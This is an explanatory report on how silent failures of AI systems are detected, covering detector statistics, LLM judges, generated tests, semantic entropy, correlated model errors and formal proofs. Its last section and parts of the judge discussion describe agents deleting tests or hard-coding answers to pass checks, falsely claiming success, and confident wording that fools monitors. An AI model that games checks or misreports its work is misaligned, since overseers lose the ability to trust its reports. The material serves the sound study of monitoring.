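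The 41 incidents that monitoring missed still have error codes, so they were not silent in the sense of the other two collections. The client's software would have received a signal that the request had failed, but no alarm reached Microsoft's engineers first.

| Collection | How an incident got in | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Automated checks stayed green, and the owner later completed a full postmortem | All 22 silent, by selection |
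| Bajaj | Someone documented the harm in a public source | 53% of 36 silent |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Microsoft's incident system rated it at one of two severity levels | None of 156 without an error code; 26% missed by monitoring |

One set of incidents could produce all three results. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur and exactly half are silent. A company's incident system records all 500 of the loud ones, because alarms create the records, but only 50 of the silent ones. The silent share in its records is then

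50 / (500 + 50) ≈ 9%

Public sources work the other way. An outage of two hours seldom ends up in court, whereas false information that harmed a customer may. If 5 of the loud incidents and 25 of the silent ones reach a public document, the share there is

25 / (5 + 25) ≈ 83%

In a record that includes only silent incidents, the silent share is 100%. These numbers are invented, but selection skews real collections in the same directions.

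Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 were all in its inference service, and each returned ordinary-looking text. Wu suggests that failures are loud in inference services and silent in the agent software above them, but these bugs make it doubtful that the layer alone explains the difference. A similar bug at Microsoft might never have entered the incident system, or might have entered at a low severity that Ranganathan and colleagues excluded. The postmortems are also a selected sample, because Anthropic wrote both after many users had complained. A bug that made answers slightly worse without provoking complaints would have no postmortem.

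Incident counts also don't reflect the scale of each incident. The misrouting counts as one incident, although at its worst it affected 16% of the requests to a popular model, and so does a server crash that affects one customer for ten minutes. To get an unbiased estimate of how often failures are silent, people would have to check randomly chosen outputs, whether or not anything had raised an alarm. Of these sources, Wu's weekly half hour of reading comes closest to that.

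## How well semantic checks detect failures

Few companies can afford to have people read every output, so they rely on automatic detectors to choose which ones a person should look at. Two rates describe a detector: its coverage *c*, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct outputs that it flags. The person who receives an alarm needs a different number, the chance that the flagged output is really wrong. This also depends on the base rate *b*, the share of all outputs that are wrong:

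P(wrong | alarm) = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a detector flags 58.8% of wrong outputs and 26.8% of correct ones, like the agents in Kraishan's experiment, and monitors a system that gets 2% of its outputs wrong. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 118 of the 200 wrong ones and 2,626 of the 9,800 correct ones, so the chance that an alarm is right is

0.02 × 0.588 / (0.02 × 0.588 + 0.98 × 0.268) ≈ 0.04

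A reviewer would need to open about 23 flagged outputs to find one failure, compared with 50 picked at random. The detector saves about half the work, but it still misses 82 failures.

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than raising coverage. If this detector caught every wrong output, only 7% of its alarms would be right. If it kept its coverage of 58.8% but flagged 1.2% of correct outputs, half of its alarms would be right.

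### Contracts and assertions

The simplest semantic check is a contract, a list of conditions that a correct run must meet. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested one on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled each request correctly by looking up the customer and the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, and then paying the refund or passing the case to a person. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty copies of these runs, each with one fault from six types, to compare with 100 correct runs.

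A contract of eight rules, such as "check eligibility before any refund", caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms. No rule covered the other two types, so the contract missed every run in which the agent fetched the order twice instead of reading the policy, or added an invented promise to its reply. Mohammadi then wrote a rule that required the agent to call the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 runs with the skipped policy and flagged no correct scripted run. But on runs by a real language-model agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original contract had passed. A real agent can take sensible steps in an order that whoever wrote the rule did not expect.

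A contract takes little compute to check and is easy to understand, but someone has to think of each condition. Many researchers now use language models to generate the conditions.

### Tests that language models write

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a language model helped decide whether software was behaving correctly. In 65 of them, the model wrote a check, such as an assertion, for other software to run; in 16, it gave the verdict itself.

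Mughal and Bilal classified each oracle by what could justify its verdict. The most common basis was a written description of what the program should do (35 studies). In 17 studies it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it was only what the model had learned in training. 42 of the 83 needed no specification. Such oracles work on the many programs that lack one, but if a programmer disputes a verdict, there may be nothing independent to check it against.

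Thirty-eight studies reported checks that were too weak, and 11 reported checks that were too strict. These figures count the studies that mention a problem, not how often it occurs. For example, a test of a leap-year function is too weak if it only checks that any year the function calls a leap year is divisible by 4, because a faulty function that calls 1900 a leap year would pass. Fifty-two studies compared their checks with known ones, but only 13 injected faults to find out whether the checks caught them, so the field has little data on what share of faults these checks detect.

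An oracle based on existing code can also mislead, because the code may be wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often generated tests treat a fault as correct behavior. The researchers took 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and injected small faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and correct versions.

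| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on the faulty code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fails only on the correct code, so it enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise that error.

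Test-writing tools do even worse in practice than the table indicates, because they normally discard any test that fails on the current code, including every test that reveals the fault. Of the tests that remain, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) pass only if the fault is present. Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through later changes to the libraries, and 83 to 91% still required the fault at the end. A programmer who repairs the fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the repair is wrong.

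These percentages apply to artificial faults that the existing tests had missed, so they don't show what share of all generated tests enforce a mistake. But any test derived from a program's behavior can enforce a mistake, because it can detect a later change in that behavior but not whether the behavior was right to begin with.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another kind of detector needs no specification. It asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method, software samples *K* answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would thus count as one answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

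*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose the invoice reader samples its answer and reads the German invoice ten times. If seven readings give 13,250 euros and three give 132.50, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

If all ten readings give the same wrong figure, 13,250, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten correct readings. The method can detect only mistakes that vary between samples. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 2024 result as detecting a subset of hallucinations, which Farquhar and colleagues called confabulations.

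Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can miss many wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the model's overall error rate of 52%.

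These figures imply that flagging every answer with less than 80% agreement would catch about 29% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and flag about 17% of its right ones. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, the rates are 61% and 27%. Low agreement was therefore a weaker sign of error for GPT-4.1, which gave more consistent answers. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones answer far more of these questions correctly, so the rates may not apply to them.

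In long answers, semantic entropy also detects the first false claim in a series better than the false claims that follow it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers by four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The entropy was 28 to 34% lower, on average, for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as numerous. For example, once a model has wrongly written that a scientist was born in Vienna, it may consistently go on to describe a Viennese school, which the older vocabulary would call error propagation.

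Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. (Gal also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.) They asked two models each question in 30 different wordings, under several instructions and sampling settings. They separated errors that some variation corrected, errors that persisted under every variation, and answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. The detectors gave higher scores to expressed uncertainty than to confident mistakes.

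An answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" already warns the user, so it is close to a signaled failure. A detector can therefore score well on a mixed test by finding failures like this one, which least need a detector. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

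### A second model as judge

Companies often ask another language model to judge an output. How well this works depends heavily on what the judge can see. In Mohammadi's experiment, a 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs. But four of the six types of fault left the reply the same as in the correct run. The judge flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with those faults, depending on the type, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting these faults and its flag rate for them was just its false-alarm rate.

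| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Right alarms if 2% of runs are faulty (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and reply only | 61.3% | 33% | 4% |
| 14B model, told to check each step | 85.7% | 0% | 33% to 100% |
| Majority vote of three such checks | 84.3% | 1% | 63% |
| 8B model, told to check each step | 99.0% | 100% | 2% |

The second row gives a range because there were few correct runs. With no false alarms in 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and at that rate two out of three alarms would be false. The 8B judge flagged every correct run, so its 99% coverage does not show that it can tell failures from correct runs.

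Even the judge that checked each step was poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi used four invented promises, and this judge flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs.

Confident wording may also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judges on conversations in which a customer-service agent claimed success. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat phrases such as "successfully updated" as evidence that the task was done.

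A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were right when about 7% of the conversations were false successes. At a base rate of 2%, only about one alarm in five would be right. The classifier also depended on the vocabulary of its training data. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.83, but fell to 0.67 when the researchers trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

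Judges can do better when the question is precise. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues gave 14 models 500 tasks in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026). Each task paired a C program with a property such as "this program always terminates". Half of the programs violated the property, and the correct answers came from a competition for formal verification tools. In one run of 6,994 evaluations, the models missed 1,069 violations (false negatives) and reported 148 that did not exist (false positives).

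These counts correspond to a coverage of roughly 69% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If 2% of programs contained a violation, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The 69% coverage is an average across models that differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 found 92% of the violations and Qwen3-Coder-30B found 39%, although both correctly approved about 98% of the sound programs. Program length also affected detection. On programs of more than 100 lines, Claude Opus 4.7 found 83% of the violations and Mistral Large 3 found 12.5%.

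Claude Opus 4.7, itself one of the 14 models, sorted the 1,069 misses by cause. In 44% of them the judge had overlooked the input that triggers the violation, and in 27% it had found the problem but then dismissed it. For example, one program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches zero. If the number starts out odd, it skips zero and wraps around to a huge value, so the program never stops. Mistral Large 3 described the wraparound correctly but still concluded that the number must eventually reach zero.

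A correct observation also doesn't help if nothing acts on it, as happened with the agents that acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic quality gate caught two of them. In another batch, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none of them.

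In 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug 125 times, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation. But its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores did not affect the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed assertions. Under the 2004 definitions, these failures were unsignaled even where the judge had detected the error. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the notes were correct, so the judge's false-alarm rate is unknown.

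If a judge's two rates are known, one can correct for them when estimating how many outputs are wrong. With *a* as the share of outputs that it flags, the standard correction is

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

This estimate is very sensitive to *f*. Suppose the false-alarm rate of the detector with *c* = 0.588 and *f* = 0.268 rises to 0.28 when the company updates its agent. If 2% of outputs are still wrong, the detector flags 28.6% of all outputs, and anyone using the old value of *f* would estimate that 5.7% are wrong. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be used for another. It recommends that people also check a random sample of runs.

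### Checking claims against the environment

If an agent says it refunded $686, software can look for the refund in the database instead of judging the sentence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, false claims of success made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system's state. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This suggests that independent checks of the system's state prevent many false claims. But telecom was the only domain with such checks, had 15 false successes, and also differed from the other domains in other ways.

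Babu and Agrawal added a verification step to an agent system and tested it with planted faults that produced plausible but wrong results. Unsignaled failures fell to zero. The test shows that a suitable check can work, but because the tools were deterministic and the researchers designed both the tasks and the faults, it does not show how often a company will have such a check.

A check of the final state also misses mistakes that leave the state correct. For example, an agent that pays the correct amount without checking eligibility leaves the same record as one that checked first. Of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, 175 ended with the right refund or the right referral to a person. A state check would catch the other 125, or 42%. To catch the rest, the company needs a rule about the steps or a reader to check the reply. Combining these checks makes sense because they use different evidence.

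### When models make the same mistakes

Adding detectors helps less when they all use the same evidence in the same way. Suppose a company buys a second invoice reader and flags every invoice on which the two readers disagree. The comparison misses a wrong amount only if both readers return the same wrong amount. If each reader is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of invoices and return the same wrong amount on even fewer. But if the second reader repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, the comparison misses wrong amounts on 3% of invoices.

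Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The researchers ran all 27 on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of them, far more than independent failures would have produced.

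Language models have more in common than those students did, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They actually agreed substantially more often, and the rate reached 97% for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which is a problem for a company that wants to use the best available model to check another model's answers.

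*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) considers pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, and measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. In every other pair the answers differ, so comparing them would reveal a problem. If the share is 0.3, the comparison has a coverage of 70%, meaning it detects 70% of the pairs that contain a wrong answer.

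In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, at least for the two smaller sizes. Using a different company's model therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Repeated votes from one model don't guarantee it either, and they brought no measurable gain for Mohammadi's judge. Some of the methods that Mughal and Bilal reviewed have a model write several versions of a program and treat their shared output as correct. Mughal and Bilal rank this as weaker evidence than agreement with an independently developed program.

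Redundancy still helps when the second source of information is independent of the first. A purchase order is a better check on the invoice reader than a second reader is, because the purchase order does not depend on interpreting the invoice's commas.

### Turning a requirement into a proof

For some tasks, developers can turn a semantic requirement into an execution check. In the programming language Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, much as an ordinary type checker rejects text in a numeric field. This check requires no knowledge of the subject. If a language model writes a proof with a gap, Lean signals the failure by returning an error.

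In the earlier notation, the set *W* of outputs that pass an execution check was the same for every input, while the set *C*(*x*) of correct outputs changed. In Lean, *x* is a formal statement and the outputs that pass are the valid proofs of that statement, so *W* also depends on *x*. It equals *C*(*x*) unless the kernel has a bug or someone adds an unsound assumption. Neither a judge's misplaced confidence nor a mistake shared by several models can get an invalid proof accepted.

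A formal statement can be proved and still not be the one people intended. Suppose a company wants to prove that its payment program never overdraws an account, and states the requirement as "the balance minus the payment is at least zero". If the amounts are natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement is true for every payment and proving it doesn't show that the program prevents overdrafts. Similarly, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in ascending order. A complete specification of sorting must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

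A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are often much shorter than the proof, but checking them isn't always easy. Bayer and colleagues had to exclude tasks with incorrect specifications from the verification competition's collection. They had earlier tried about 1,000 test programs for another verification tool and kept only 179, partly because the right answer for some of the others depended on the compiler or on how one reads the C standard.

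Many tasks have no suitable formal statement. For example, a company can formally prove that its program pays exactly the amount in a certain field, but it cannot prove that the marks on a supplier's invoice mean 132.50.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The detectors' coverage has mostly been measured on mistakes that nobody designed to escape them. But an agent that has to pass a check may find a way to do so without doing the task. For example, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test, or write code that returns the expected answer only for that test's input, so that every check passes while the program is still broken.

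In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of such cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The choice of model changed the rate nearly eightyfold in these scenarios, but the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

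Semantic detectors are also vulnerable to misleading wording. In a small test in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, rewriting an agent's admission of failure as a confident claim of success, with the rest of the run unchanged, changed the verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases for both the judges and the word-based classifier. An agent that learned to write this way would lower a detector's coverage without getting better at its task.

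Suppose an agent makes accidental mistakes in 2% of its runs and a check catches 90% of them. The check then misses mistakes in 0.2% of runs. If the agent also cheats in 4% of its runs and the check accepts every cheat, accepted cheats outnumber missed mistakes by 20 to one. If the agent cheats in only 1% of its runs, the ratio is still five to one.
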